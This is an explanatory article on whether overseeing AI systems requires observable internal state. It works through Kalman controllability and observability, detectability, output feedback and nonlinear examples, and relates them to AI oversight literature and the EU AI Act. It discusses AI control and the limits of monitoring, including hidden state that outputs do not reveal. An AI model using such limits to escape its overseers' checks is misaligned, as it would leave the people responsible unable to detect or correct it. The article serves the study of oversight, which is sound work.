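# Does oversight of AI systems require formal observability of their internal state?

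## What do controllability and observability mean, and why link them to oversight?

Control theory, a branch of engineering and applied mathematics, studies how to make a system behave in a desired way by adjusting its inputs. Two of its basic concepts are controllability and observability. Roughly, a system is controllable if its inputs can bring it into any condition, and observable if its condition can be worked out from its outputs. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman defined both concepts precisely around 1960, with cars, aircraft and chemical reactors among his examples. Some people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed these terms. They tend to argue that nobody can control what they cannot measure, and that the internal state of a large AI model is mostly opaque, even to its developers, so nobody can really oversee such a model until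 its internal state becomes observable. Whether this argument holds depends a good deal on what "control", "measure" and "observable" mean in it.

### State, input and output

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman called the object under control the plant, and one of his examples was a car. The inputs are the quantities a controller can change, here through the accelerator and the steering wheel. The outputs are the quantities a controller can measure directly, such as the speed on the speedometer. The state is the smallest set of numbers needed to predict how the plant will behave, given its future inputs, so it captures everything in the plant's past that matters for its future. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough if we ignore fuel and tyre wear. Feedback means choosing the next input based on the measured outputs, as when a driver glances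 at the speedometer and eases off the accelerator.

The standard model for a plant that moves in discrete steps has two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers, u is the input and y is the output. The matrix A describes how the state would change without any input, B describes how the inputs affect the state, and C describes which combinations of the state variables the instruments measure. The model is linear, so effects add up and doubling an input doubles its effect. In the car example, each step lasts one second and u is the change in speed that the pedals cause during that second. The new position is the old position plus the old speed, and the new speed is the old speed plus u. So A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, 1).

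### Kalman's two tests

A system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other in finite time. This definition does not involve outputs. Kalman's 1960 definition required only that inputs could bring every state to zero. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, kept the word "controllable" for that property and called a state "reachable" if inputs can produce it starting from zero. In the discrete-time model, a system that can reach every state from zero can also get from any state to any other, so the modern definition matches his complete reachability. Kalman's controllability and reachability coincide whenever the state matrix A is invertible.

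The test for controllability comes from applying the first equation n times:

x(n) = Aⁿx(0) + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0) + … + ABu(n−2) + Bu(n−1)

The columns of B are the directions in which the latest input can push the state. The columns of AB are the directions in which the input one step earlier can have pushed it by now, after the plant's dynamics have carried that push forward, and so on for earlier inputs. The system is controllable exactly when the matrices B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B together have n linearly independent columns. Going back more than n steps adds no new directions, because once one step back adds none, no earlier step does either. In the car, B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1), which are independent, so the car is controllable. For example, speeding up by one metre per second and then braking by the same amount takes it from rest to rest one metre further on.

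A system is observable if an observer can work out its initial state from the inputs and outputs over a finite time. The observer knows the inputs and can subtract their effect from the outputs, which leaves Cx(0) at the start, CAx(0) one step later, CA²x(0) after that, and so on. Each row of these matrices gives one linear equation in the n unknown entries of x(0), so the system is observable exactly when C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ together have n linearly independent rows.

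With only a speedometer, the car fails this test. C and CA are both (0, 1), so a second reading gives the same equation as the first, and the position appears in neither. With a position sensor instead, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1), so the car passes. Subtracting the first position from the second gives the speed. The right sensor can therefore be enough to determine several state variables.

Two different states of a system are indistinguishable if they produce the same outputs under every input the observer can apply. For example, if a car's only output is its speedometer reading, being at kilometre 3 and being at kilometre 40 at the same speed are indistinguishable states, because the same pedal inputs produce the same readings from either position. A linear system is observable exactly when no two different states are indistinguishable.

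An overseer usually cares more about a system's current state than its initial one. A system is reconstructible if past inputs and outputs are enough to determine its current state, though perhaps not its initial one. For example, suppose a controller overwrites a memory cell with no display every second. After one second, the last value written gives the cell's current contents, but its original contents cannot be recovered. In the linear model, observability and reconstructibility can differ only when A has no inverse, meaning that the dynamics destroy information. Kalman remarked in 1968 that the older literature, starting with his own work, had used "observability" for what he by then called constructibility, another name for reconstructibility.

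The two tests look alike because of a duality that Kalman proved in 1960. Every linear system has a dual, obtained by transposing its matrices and swapping the roles of inputs and outputs, and a system is controllable exactly when its dual is observable. A controllable system need not itself be observable, and the car with a speedometer is controllable but not observable. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963), Kalman added that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. Someone who recorded only the car's pedal movements and speedometer readings could work out the law by which its speed changes, but would find no trace of its position.

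Software engineers use "observability" in a different sense, to mean how well logs, traces and dashboards let them find out what a running program is doing. The two senses overlap, but neither implies the other. A car that recorded only its speed, a thousand times a second, would have excellent logs but fail Kalman's test, because its position can't be worked out from speed alone. A car with only a position sensor would pass with two readings, since the change in position also gives its speed.

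### What an overseer has to be able to do

Oversight of an AI system means watching it while holding the power to correct, restrict or stop it. The overseer can be a person, a group of people or another program. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and AI policy use "oversight" and "control", and found that they often conflate the two. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for what is done before or during operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for what is done in governance or after the event, often to detect and remedy failures. They call the two together "supervision", which is closest to oversight as defined above. They hold that any oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control. For example, an anomaly detector that alerts a member of staff can prevent harm only if that person can then intervene.

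Manheim and Homewood think the ability to detect failures is the only thing every form of oversight needs. They add that an overseer generally needs to understand the system's inputs and outputs, its design and components, how the parts interact, and how the whole system responds to different kinds of change. Such understanding requires much more than watching outputs, and it also differs from knowing the value of every state variable at a given moment. A mechanic, for example, can understand a gearbox thoroughly without knowing which gear a particular car is in.

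The European Union's AI Act contains a legal list of the abilities in question. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate:

- to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies;
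- to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

None of the five items mentions internal state. The item on interpretation comes closest, since some interpretation tools look inside a model, but the overseer has to interpret the output. Monitoring concerns the system's operation, and the last two items concern the power to act. A legal text shows what legislators chose to demand, which may be less than safety requires. The article also does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the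 Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The deadlines were extended by an amending law, published on 24 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It says that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. A reviewer who has them need not understand every internal computation, provided that other safeguards, such as limits on what the system may do without further permission, keep its activity within bounds that people can assess.

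### Where the demand for observable internals comes from

The contrary view also has support in Kalman's own work. In 1960 he wrote that for control "one must be able to measure the behaviour of the plant". By this he meant its outputs, and he explained that a controller that cannot measure the state directly will base its actions on present and past outputs.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014) later put the requirement more strongly in *Safety management*, which draws on experience in the nuclear industry. They give four necessary conditions for successful control: there should be a model of the system, the system should be observable, it should be controllable, and a preference relation should separate desired outcomes from undesired ones. By observable they mean that "it should be possible to determine the state of the system". Their view of safety helps explain this condition. They divide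 the possible states into safe and unsafe regions, and the task of control is to keep the system in a safe region or bring it back to one. If safety depends on the system's state, it seems natural that somebody must be able to find out what that state is. They present the four conditions as general requirements and apply them to whole organisations, including staff, technology and paperwork, for which nobody has a matrix A with which to test observability.

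Manheim and Homewood write that "controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback", citing Kalman's 1960 work in support. This is a reasonable summary of what Kalman thought control requires, but it does not describe controllability in his technical sense, which concerns only what inputs can do. Manheim and Homewood also list "sufficient observability" among the things that make technical control of an AI system possible, without saying how much is sufficient. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise describes human oversight as part of a control loop, but in that loop the AI system makes some of the decisions, so its role is closer to the controller's than to the plant's.

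The most ambitious proposal to apply control theory to AI is Perrier's (2025) position paper, *Out of Control*. Perrier argues that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has two gaps. Much of it consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare, and it has no agreed account of where in an AI system each safety measure acts or how the measures affect one another. Perrier proposes making formal control theory central to alignment research and arranging the measures in an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware at the bottom through training, behaviour and interpretability to society at the top. Each layer has its own state variables, measurable signals and points at which a controller can act.

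A toy model in the paper shows how two of the layers would fit together. In the training layer the state is the list w of the model's n parameters, and an optimiser changes it by an update u:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

In the behaviour layer, the output is a single score, for instance for toxicity, which is a weighted sum of the parameters plus noise. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that computes a running estimate of a state from noisy outputs, estimates the parameters from the score, and the controller acts on the estimate. The model passes Kalman's test for controllability because the update can move every parameter directly. However, it fails his test for observability if it has more than one parameter. A is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, so every row of the observability test is the same row of weights and the rank is one. The score therefore reveals only one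 weighted sum of the parameters, but that sum is the quantity that the supervision in the example aims to hold near a target.

Perrier does not make full observability a condition of control. He describes the states of the middle layers, which include training, behaviour and interpretability, as "only partially observable", and recommends estimation for that reason. Some object that AI systems are too large and too nonlinear for such methods. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control exist to deal with uncertainty, and that approximate models can still yield useful bounds. Others would rather study a model's internal circuits. Perrier replies that the two approaches complement each other, since knowledge of the circuits can improve the controller's model of the system. He offers the toy example only as an illustration, and it is too simple to show that these methods work for a real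 language model.

### The inference in six steps

None of these authors sets out the whole argument from control to observable internals. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. To control a system is to keep its state within an acceptable region, or to bring it back there.
2. A controller can do this only if it can determine the state from what it measures.
3. To oversee an AI system is to control it, with the overseer as the controller and the AI system as the plant.
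4. The state of an AI system includes its internals, such as its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes an input.
5. The outputs that an overseer ordinarily sees, which are text and actions, do not determine those internals.
6. Therefore nobody can oversee an AI system until its internals are observable.

Premises 1 and 2 are general claims about control that can be tested mathematically. Premise 3 is an analogy. Premises 4 and 5 concern how AI systems are built and what their behaviour reveals, so they require evidence about actual models. The argument depends most on premise 2, which is much stronger than Kalman's remark about measuring the behaviour of the plant. If his remark replaces premise 2, the conclusion no longer follows, because text and actions are behaviour that an overseer can measure. Intermediate conditions are also possible, such as detectability,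 which requires only that any part of the state the outputs don't reveal decays on its own.

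## Can a linear system be controlled without being observable?

A controller can bring some linear systems to rest, and hold them there, without being able to work out their full state, but for other linear systems no controller can do this. Whether it is possible depends on how the hidden part of the state behaves when left alone. A system with two state variables is enough to show both cases.

### A system with two state variables

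Consider the system

x₁(t+1) = 1.2x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + u(t)

Here A has 1.2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and B is the column (1, 1). Without input, x₁ grows by 20% at each step and x₂ halves. The numbers 1.2 and 0.5 are the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which certain patterns in the state multiply at each step. A pattern shrinks toward zero if its eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Stabilizing the system means making both variables approach zero from any starting state.

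The system is controllable, because B = (1, 1) and AB = (1.2, 0.5) point in different directions. For example, the inputs −1.7 and then 0.6 take the state from (1, 1) to (−0.5, −1.2) and then to (0, 0). But nobody can calculate those inputs without knowing the starting state. If it is actually (1.01, 1), the same inputs leave x₁ at 0.0144 instead of zero, and it then grows by a fifth at each step. Controllability guarantees that a suitable sequence of inputs exists for each starting state, but not that a controller can find it without a measurement of that state.

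### Why neither property implies the other

That calculation did not use the matrix C. Controllability depends only on A and B, so adding a sensor never makes a system more controllable. Kalman described controllability in 1963 as "completely independent" of how the outputs are formed. Observability depends only on A and C, so adding a motor never makes a system more observable. Huerta and Monzón (2025) point out in *Reciprocal relationship between detectability and observability in a non-uniform setting* that B does not influence observability.

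Suppose a single sensor reads x₁, so that C = (1, 0). Then CA = (1.2, 0), a multiple of C, so x₂ never affects the readings and the system is unobservable, even though it is controllable.

Duality is consistent with this because it relates the controllability of one system to the observability of another. The dual of this example has the same A, the input column (1, 0) and the output row (1, 1). Its input never reaches x₂, so the dual is uncontrollable. Its output is x₁ + x₂, and two successive readings determine both variables, so it is observable. Duality lets engineers turn a theorem about controllability into one about observability.

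A single device can have one part of its state that is controllable but not observable, and another that is observable but not controllable. Kalman's example was a circuit with an inductor and a capacitor whose values are matched so that the circuit behaves from outside like a plain resistor. The input is a voltage and the output is the current that flows in. The voltage changes the sum of the inductor's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but the current does not reveal that sum. The current reveals their difference, which the voltage cannot change.

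### The Kalman decomposition

Kalman proved that every linear system splits up in this way. With a suitable choice of coordinates, its state divides into four parts, any of which may be empty:

- a part that inputs influence and outputs reveal;
- a part that inputs influence but outputs do not reveal;
- a part that outputs reveal but inputs do not influence;
- a part that inputs do not influence and outputs do not reveal.

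Each part has the same size in any suitable coordinates. In the example with C = (1, 0), x₁ makes up the first part and x₂ the second, and the other two are empty.

The controllable and observable parts are easy to identify when A is diagonal and its eigenvalues all differ. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, showed that inputs then influence every variable whose row in B is not zero, and outputs reveal every variable whose column in C is not zero. The eigenvalues must differ for this test to work. If x₁ and x₂ both halved at each step and the input pushed both by the same amount, their difference would keep halving whatever the controller did.

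Gilbert warned that engineers who describe a system only by the relation between its inputs and outputs can miss "hidden instabilities", because that relation covers only the first of the four parts. He also showed that connecting two systems, each controllable and observable on its own, can produce a combined system that is neither, so testing each component separately is not enough to show that the whole is controllable or observable.

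### When the hidden part decays, and when it grows

With the sensor on x₁, the simple rule u = −0.9y stabilizes the example. Substituting it into the two equations gives

x₁(t+1) = 0.3x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) − 0.9x₁(t)

The eigenvalues are now 0.3 and 0.5, so both variables decay to zero. From (1, 1) the state moves to (0.3, −0.4), then to (0.09, −0.47), and after ten steps both variables are within 0.004 of zero. The controller never measures x₂ and could not determine its starting value from any amount of data. The rule works because x₂ shrinks by itself and the input that disturbs it soon fades.

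If the sensor measures x₂ instead, so that C = (0, 1), the hidden variable is x₁, which grows. Two possible starts that differ by 0.01 in x₁ and agree in x₂ give the same first reading, so any controller applies the same input to both. That input changes x₂ equally in the two cases, so the second reading is also the same, and so on. Meanwhile, the gap in x₁ grows by 20% at each step, reaching about 0.38 after 20 steps and 91 after 50. By then, x₁ must be at least 45 away from zero in one of the two cases. More memory or computing power would not help the controller, because the readings are the same in both cases. Random inputs would not help either, because the same random draws would have the same effect on both.

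The system is still controllable. For each of the two starting states, some sequence of inputs brings the state to zero, but the sequences differ and the readings don't show which one to use.

The readings can also look normal while x₁ grows. With the sensor on x₂, they follow y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t), the rule for a stable one-variable system. A controller that applies u = −0.5y brings the reading to zero in one step and keeps it there. If the system starts at (1, 1), x₁ meanwhile climbs from 0.7 after the first step to about 22 after the twentieth.

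### The Hautus test

The Hautus test finds hidden patterns by checking one eigenvalue at a time. For each eigenvalue λ of A, the test stacks A − λI on top of C, where I is the identity matrix. If the stacked matrix has n linearly independent columns for every λ, the system is observable. Otherwise, for some λ, there is a nonzero vector v with Av = λv and Cv = 0. Without input, a state that starts at v is multiplied by λ at each step and produces no output.

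Unlike the rank test for observability, this test shows which pattern is hidden and whether it decays. A discrete-time system is detectable if it passes the test for every eigenvalue with absolute value 1 or more. In continuous time, it must pass for every eigenvalue whose real part is zero or positive, as in the lecture notes *Stabilizability & Detectability*. Placing the columns of B beside A − λI gives a matching test for stabilizability.

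With the sensor on x₁, the test fails only at λ = 0.5, where the matrix has rows (0.7, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so its second column is all zeros. The hidden pattern decays, so the system is detectable but not observable. With the sensor on x₂, the test fails at λ = 1.2, and the system is not detectable.

The car with only a speedometer is a borderline case. Its hidden position has eigenvalue 1, so an error in the assumed position neither grows nor shrinks. The car is therefore not detectable, and a controller that uses only the speedometer can stop it but cannot park it at a chosen spot.

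### What output feedback can stabilize

Output feedback can stabilize a linear system exactly when the system is both stabilizable and detectable. Output feedback here includes any controller that uses measured outputs and its own memory.

Both conditions are necessary. To see why detectability is, suppose the system is not detectable. Then some nonzero v satisfies Cv = 0 and Av = λv, with λ at least 1 in absolute value. Suppose two copies of the system, with identical controllers, start at x and x + v. Both produce the output Cx, so both receive the same input, and one step later their states differ by λv. Their outputs are still equal because Cv = 0. After t steps the states differ by λᵗv, which does not shrink, so the two copies cannot both approach zero. If λ is complex, the real part of v can be used as the initial difference instead.

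Suppose instead that the system is not stabilizable. Then some nonzero row vector w satisfies wB = 0 and wA = λw, again with |λ| ≥ 1. Each step multiplies wx by λ, whatever the input, so wx never converges to zero unless it starts there.

The first half of this argument also limits what anyone can estimate. Peet states in *Observability* that an algorithm whose estimate converges to the true state exists if and only if the system is detectable, and stresses that this holds for algorithms of any design.

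### The state estimator and the separation principle

Proving that the two conditions are also sufficient requires constructing a working controller, which in general needs memory. For example, suppose the car has a position sensor and the pedal input depends only on the current position, u = −ky. The eigenvalues are then 1 ± √(−k), and for every k at least one has absolute value 1 or more, so no rule of this form brings the car to rest at a chosen point. A controller that stores the previous position can calculate the speed and brake in time.

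The standard way to use memory is a state estimator, which runs a copy of the model alongside the real system. Write x̂ for its current estimate of the state. At each step the controller does the following:

1. It computes Cx̂, the reading that the sensor would give if the estimate were correct.
2. It subtracts this from the actual reading y.
3. It applies the input u = −Kx̂, treating the estimate as if it were the true state.
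4. It moves the estimate forward with the model and corrects it in proportion to the difference in readings: x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + L(y(t) − Cx̂(t)).

The designer chooses the matrices K and L. Subtracting the last equation from the system's own equation shows how the error e = x − x̂ develops:

e(t+1) = (A − LC)e(t)

The input has cancelled out, so the error shrinks or grows in the same way whatever the controller does. Some choice of L makes it die away exactly when the system is detectable. The state itself follows

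x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t) + BKe(t)

Some choice of K makes A − BK stable exactly when the system is stabilizable, and the last term goes to zero as the error does. The eigenvalues of the combined system are those of A − BK and A − LC. A designer can therefore choose K as if the state were known and choose L separately. This is the separation principle, which does not hold in general for nonlinear systems.

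In the example with the sensor on x₁, let L be the column (1, 0) and K the row (0.9, 0). At each step, the estimation error in x₁ falls to a fifth and the error in x₂ halves. No choice of L can change the factor 0.5, because the readings contain no information about x₂. Even so, an initial error of 1 in x₂ is below 0.001 after ten steps. The estimate becomes accurate because the effect of x₂'s initial value fades, although that value remains unknown.

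With the sensor on x₂, A − LC has the eigenvalue 1.2 for every observer gain L, so the estimation error in x₁ grows.

### Functional observability

Stabilization requires every state variable to approach zero, which is often unnecessary. A driver can hold a steady speed without knowing the car's position.

Functional observability is the corresponding weaker form of observability. It concerns a quantity z = Fx, where the matrix F picks out the combinations of state variables that matter. The system is functionally observable for z if inputs and outputs over a finite time determine z. Equivalently, any two indistinguishable states give the same value of z. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) states the test for this property, which is that adding the rows of F to the stacked matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ does not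 raise the rank.

When the sensor measures x₁, the observability matrix has rank one. Appending the row F = (1, 0) keeps the rank at one, so x₁ is functionally observable. Appending (0, 1) or (1, 1) instead raises the rank to two, so neither x₂ nor x₁ + x₂ is functionally observable.

*Unified Eigenvalue–Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (Fernando, 2026) defines a still weaker condition, functional detectability, which applies the same requirement only to patterns that do not decay. The variable x₂ meets this condition when the sensor is on x₁, and an estimate of x₂ converges, but x₁ does not meet it when the sensor is on x₂.

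Estimating a chosen quantity can be harder than steering it. An input that acts only on x₁ can still bring x₁ + x₂ to any desired value at a given moment by moving x₁ far enough, but a sensor that reads only x₁ cannot determine the sum. Montanari and colleagues show that, in general, the condition for estimating selected variables is stricter than the mathematical dual of the condition for steering them.

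An estimator for z can also be much smaller than one for the whole state. Two standard constructions are Mohamed Darouach's, which estimates chosen quantities, and David Luenberger's, which estimates the full state. *A Minimum-Order Functional Observer Beyond the Darouach and Luenberger Constructions* (2026) shows that an estimator for chosen quantities can exist even when the system is unobservable and neither construction can be used.

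Needing fewer sensors matters most in large systems. Montanari and colleagues represented a system as a graph with a link wherever one state variable influences another. Under mild assumptions, and for almost all strengths of those links, sensors are enough to estimate the variables of interest if a path leads from each of those variables to some sensor. They calculated that full observability of metabolic networks would require monitoring 8–16% of all metabolites. If only 1% of the metabolites were of interest, monitoring 0.17–0.24% of all metabolites would be enough.

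They also tested the method in two simulations. One used a standard model of a power grid with 118 nodes, in which an attacker replaced one sensor's data with a neighbouring node's data. They built many functional estimators, each using half of the sensors, and compared the estimates with the data received. They could reliably detect the attack after about a quarter of a second. Designing these estimators was up to a hundred times faster than designing full-state estimators.

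In the other simulation, an epidemic spread between US cities by air travel. Data on deaths in 4 cities were enough to estimate the number of infected people in 15 others, although the system as a whole was unobservable. The estimates gave much better predictions of when infections would peak than running the model forward from a guessed starting state. Because the epidemic model is nonlinear, the method was not guaranteed to find an estimator of minimum size. In both simulations, the estimators depended on a model of the system that the researchers already had.

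Fernando extends the separation principle to chosen quantities. His example is a spacecraft approaching a target near the Moon, with three position and three velocity variables. The thruster for the third axis fails, and only the position sensor for the first axis still works. The controller can no longer influence or observe motion along the third axis, but it can still bring the positions and velocities along the other two axes to their targets. In the model, motion along the third axis keeps oscillating without dying away. That could be a serious problem in a real docking, where the spacecraft has to line up along all three axes, so functional observability is useful only if the chosen quantities, z, include everything that matters.

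### What this means for premise 2

A controller can work on a linear system without being able to determine the system's state from what it measures, as the rule u = −0.9y shows, so premise 2 is false for linear systems. Stabilization requires only that any part of the state the outputs don't reveal decays on its own. If only some quantity z matters, that part may even persist or grow, as long as it doesn't affect z.

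Premise 1, however, concerns an acceptable region, and a state that eventually approaches zero may leave that region on the way. In the example, x₂ goes from 1 to −0.47 before it settles. If the acceptable limit were 0.4 on either side of zero, the controller would have no reading to show that x₂ had crossed it. But if both variables begin between −1 and 1, the equations guarantee that x₂ stays between −1.4 and 1.4. A limit of 1.4 is then safe without measuring x₂, but a tighter limit may require another sensor or a different rule.

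An overseer also needs some reason to believe that the hidden part is harmless, and the outputs cannot provide one. With the sensor on x₂, the readings are the same as those of a stable system without x₁. To tell the two systems apart, the overseer would need to know how the system works or have a sensor that responds to x₁.

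## What changes when the system is nonlinear?

In a nonlinear system, the input can make the state easier or harder to work out, which never happens in a linear system. Some inputs let an observer determine the state and others hide it, so the actions that steer the system also affect how much anyone can learn about it.

### Testing the two properties locally

Control theorists usually write a nonlinear system in continuous time:

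dx/dt = f(x, u)

y = h(x)

Here f gives the rate at which the state changes and h gives the output. In *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, Hermann and Krener (1977) extended Kalman's two tests to systems of this form. They pointed out that telling two states apart may require driving the system a long way from both, and that in practice it may be enough to tell a state from its neighbours. They therefore defined a local version of observability, which holds at a state if an observer can tell it from all nearby states almost immediately, while the system stays close by. They also defined a local version of controllability.

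Their test for the local version of observability, the observability rank condition, works as follows:

1. Take the output h(x).
2. Hold the input constant and compute how fast h changes as the system moves, which is the gradient of h multiplied by f(x, u). This rate is itself a function of the state.
3. Repeat step 2 on each new function, using any constant inputs.
4. Compute the gradients of all these functions at the state of interest. If n of them are linearly independent, the system passes the test at that state.

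A gradient shows how a function responds to a small change in each state variable, so n independent gradients are enough to solve for n small unknown changes. For a linear system, h is Cx and its gradient is C. The rate of change of h is CAx + CBu, whose gradient is CA because CBu does not depend on x. Higher time derivatives have gradients CA², CA³ and so on, so the test reduces to Kalman's, which does not depend on the input. In a nonlinear system, the gradients usually do depend on the input.

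Passing the test guarantees less for a nonlinear system than for a linear one. In one of Hermann and Krener's examples, the state is an angle x that the input changes, and the outputs are cos x and sin x. The system passes the test at every state, but the outputs can't distinguish x from x + 2π. The rank condition for controllability has a similar weakness. Coron's *On the stabilization of some nonlinear control systems* (2001) gives the example dx/dt = u², which passes although x can never decrease.

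### Coron's example

The French mathematician Jean-Michel Coron studied a system with one state variable in which the input decides what an observer can learn. It appears in Coron (1994), *On the stabilization of controllable and observable systems by an output feedback law*:

dx/dt = u

y = x²

A controller sets the velocity u of a point at position x on a line, and a sensor reports x². The system is controllable, and a controller that could measure x would stabilize the point at zero by setting u = −x.

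Suppose the sensor measures x² and reads 1, so x is either 1 or −1. Adding 0.5 to x moves it to 1.5 or −0.5, and the next reading, 2.25 or 0.25, shows which value x started at. Without that push, the reading stays at 1 in both cases, so waiting longer doesn't help distinguish them.

The rank condition leads to the same conclusion. The gradient of x² is 2x. The output changes at the rate 2xu, whose gradient is 2u, so with any nonzero input the system passes the test at every state, including x = 0. With zero input, only the gradient 2x remains, and the test fails at x = 0. It still passes at x = 1, because the sensor gives different readings at 1 and 1.1, but the test is local, so passing it doesn't mean that 1 can be distinguished from −1.

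The system is observable because for any two different states some input makes the outputs differ. Héctor Sussmann proved a stronger result, which Gauthier (2009) reports in *Observability (deterministic systems) and realization theory*. If an observable system is analytic, meaning that power series describe f and h near every point, a single input can separate every pair of different states. Control theorists call such an input universal. In Coron's example, any input that is not always zero is universal.

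Some inputs can also remove information from a sensor's readings. Sacchelli, Brivadis and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Output Feedback Stabilization of Non-uniformly Observable Dissipative Systems*, give the example of the Ćuk converter, a circuit that changes one direct voltage into another. It has two inductors and two capacitors, and the input u, between 0 and 1, sets how a switch divides its time between two positions. The only sensor reads the charge on one capacitor. For any constant u strictly between 0 and 1, the sensor's readings determine all four state variables. If a controller holds u at 1, the first inductor no longer affects the measured capacitor. If it holds u at 0, the second inductor and the other capacitor no longer affect it. In both cases, the readings no longer determine the circuit's full state.

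### Why a fixed rule fails and an alternating rule works

In Coron's example, a controller without memory has to choose u from the current reading alone, so it gives the point the same velocity at 1 and at −1. But the point needs to move left from one of these positions and right from the other.

Coron proved that memory, which would let a controller push, compare two readings and then steer, is not enough if the controller follows a continuous rule that does not change with time. Brivadis, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) adapt his proof to a wider class of systems in *New perspectives on output feedback stabilization at an unobservable target*. Write w for the controller's memory and F(x, w) for the velocity of the pair (x, w). The proof uses the index of an equilibrium, a whole number that counts, with a sign for orientation, how many times a velocity field's direction covers all possible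 directions as one moves over a small sphere around that point. If all nearby trajectories settle at the equilibrium, the index of −F is 1. But the controller receives only x², so F(−x, w) = F(x, w). Replacing x by −x therefore leaves the field unchanged but reverses the sign of the index, so the index must be 0 and the nearby trajectories cannot all settle at the equilibrium.

The proof requires the controller's memory to come to rest along with the system, so a controller cannot avoid the result by running a clock in its memory.

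A clock makes the problem easy. Suppose the controller reads y once a second and moves the point by √y, to the right in odd seconds and to the left in even seconds. From −1, the first move takes the point to 0, where y is 0 and all later moves have length zero. From 1, the first move takes it to 2, the sensor reads 4, and the second move takes it to 0. The controller never works out which side the point started on. Its first move is correct if x is negative, and if x is positive, the second move makes up for the first.

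Coron, Praly and Teel (1995), in *Feedback Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems*, use the same idea to prove that a periodic rule based only on the current output can stabilize a broad class of systems with one state variable. For systems with more variables, they describe a controller that repeats two phases. In the first, it excites the system with a chosen input and computes 2n + 1 weighted averages of the outputs, which are enough to determine the n state variables. In the second, it uses the result to steer the system to the target. The excitation must vanish whenever the output is zero, or it would disturb a system already at rest. This method needs two kinds of observability. Some input must separate any two different states, and only the target may produce zero output under zero input. The method also needs inputs that can bring nearby states to the target quickly, and it is guaranteed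 to work only from starting states near the target.

In some nonlinear systems, a continuous control rule may have to vary with time even when it uses the whole state. Roger Brockett showed in 1983 that the system dx₁/dt = u₁, dx₂/dt = u₂, dx₃/dt = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁ is controllable but that no continuous, time-invariant rule stabilizes it. Such a rule can exist only if small states and inputs can produce every small velocity. In this system, a velocity purely in the third direction would require u₁ = u₂ = 0, which makes the third velocity zero as well. A rule that varies periodically with time does stabilize the system. Full observability is therefore not sufficient for control by a fixed continuous rule, and it is not always necessary either.

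### Two conditions that output feedback must meet

Brivadis and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary for stabilizing a nonlinear system by output feedback. In both, the target is the zero state, and "zero input" means the input the controller applies once everything is at rest there.

The first condition is that any state that produces zero output forever under zero input must move to the target by itself. A controller at rest that receives only zeros keeps applying zero input, so it will not steer such a state to the target. For linear systems, this condition is the same as detectability.

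The second condition is that any two indistinguishable states must share an input that brings both of them to the target. The proof runs two copies of the system side by side:

1. Suppose that a controller stabilizes the system and that the states a and b are indistinguishable. Start one copy at a, with the controller's memory at zero, and record the input v that the controller applies. The state approaches the target.
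2. Start the second copy at b and apply the recorded input v, without any controller. Since no input separates a from b, this copy produces the same outputs as the first.
3. A controller attached to the second copy, again with its memory at zero, would receive those same outputs and so would apply v itself. The second copy therefore moves just as it would under the controller.
4. The controller stabilizes the system from b as well, so the second copy also approaches the target. The input v has brought both states there.

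A simple case shows why the second condition is not enough without the first. Suppose a tank contains an amount r of residue that no instrument measures and only flushing removes, with dr/dt = −u²r, where u is the rate of flushing. Steady flushing clears any amount, so the same input works for all amounts and a controller can remove the residue without measuring it. But a controller that stops flushing when it is at rest will leave the residue where it is.

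Coron's example meets both conditions. Only x = 0 produces zero output under zero input, and the system has no indistinguishable states. But no time-invariant output feedback stabilizes it, so the two conditions, though necessary for stabilization by such feedback, are not sufficient.

### How much observability is enough

Theorems that guarantee output feedback differ mainly in the observability they assume. Andrieu, Brivadis and colleagues (2024), in *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability*, compare four assumptions, here from strongest to weakest:

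- under every input, any two different states produce different outputs;
- under zero input, any two different states produce different outputs;
- some single input makes every pair of different states produce different outputs;
- for each pair of different states, some input makes their outputs differ.

Coron's example satisfies only the last two. For analytic systems these two are equivalent, by Sussmann's result on universal inputs.

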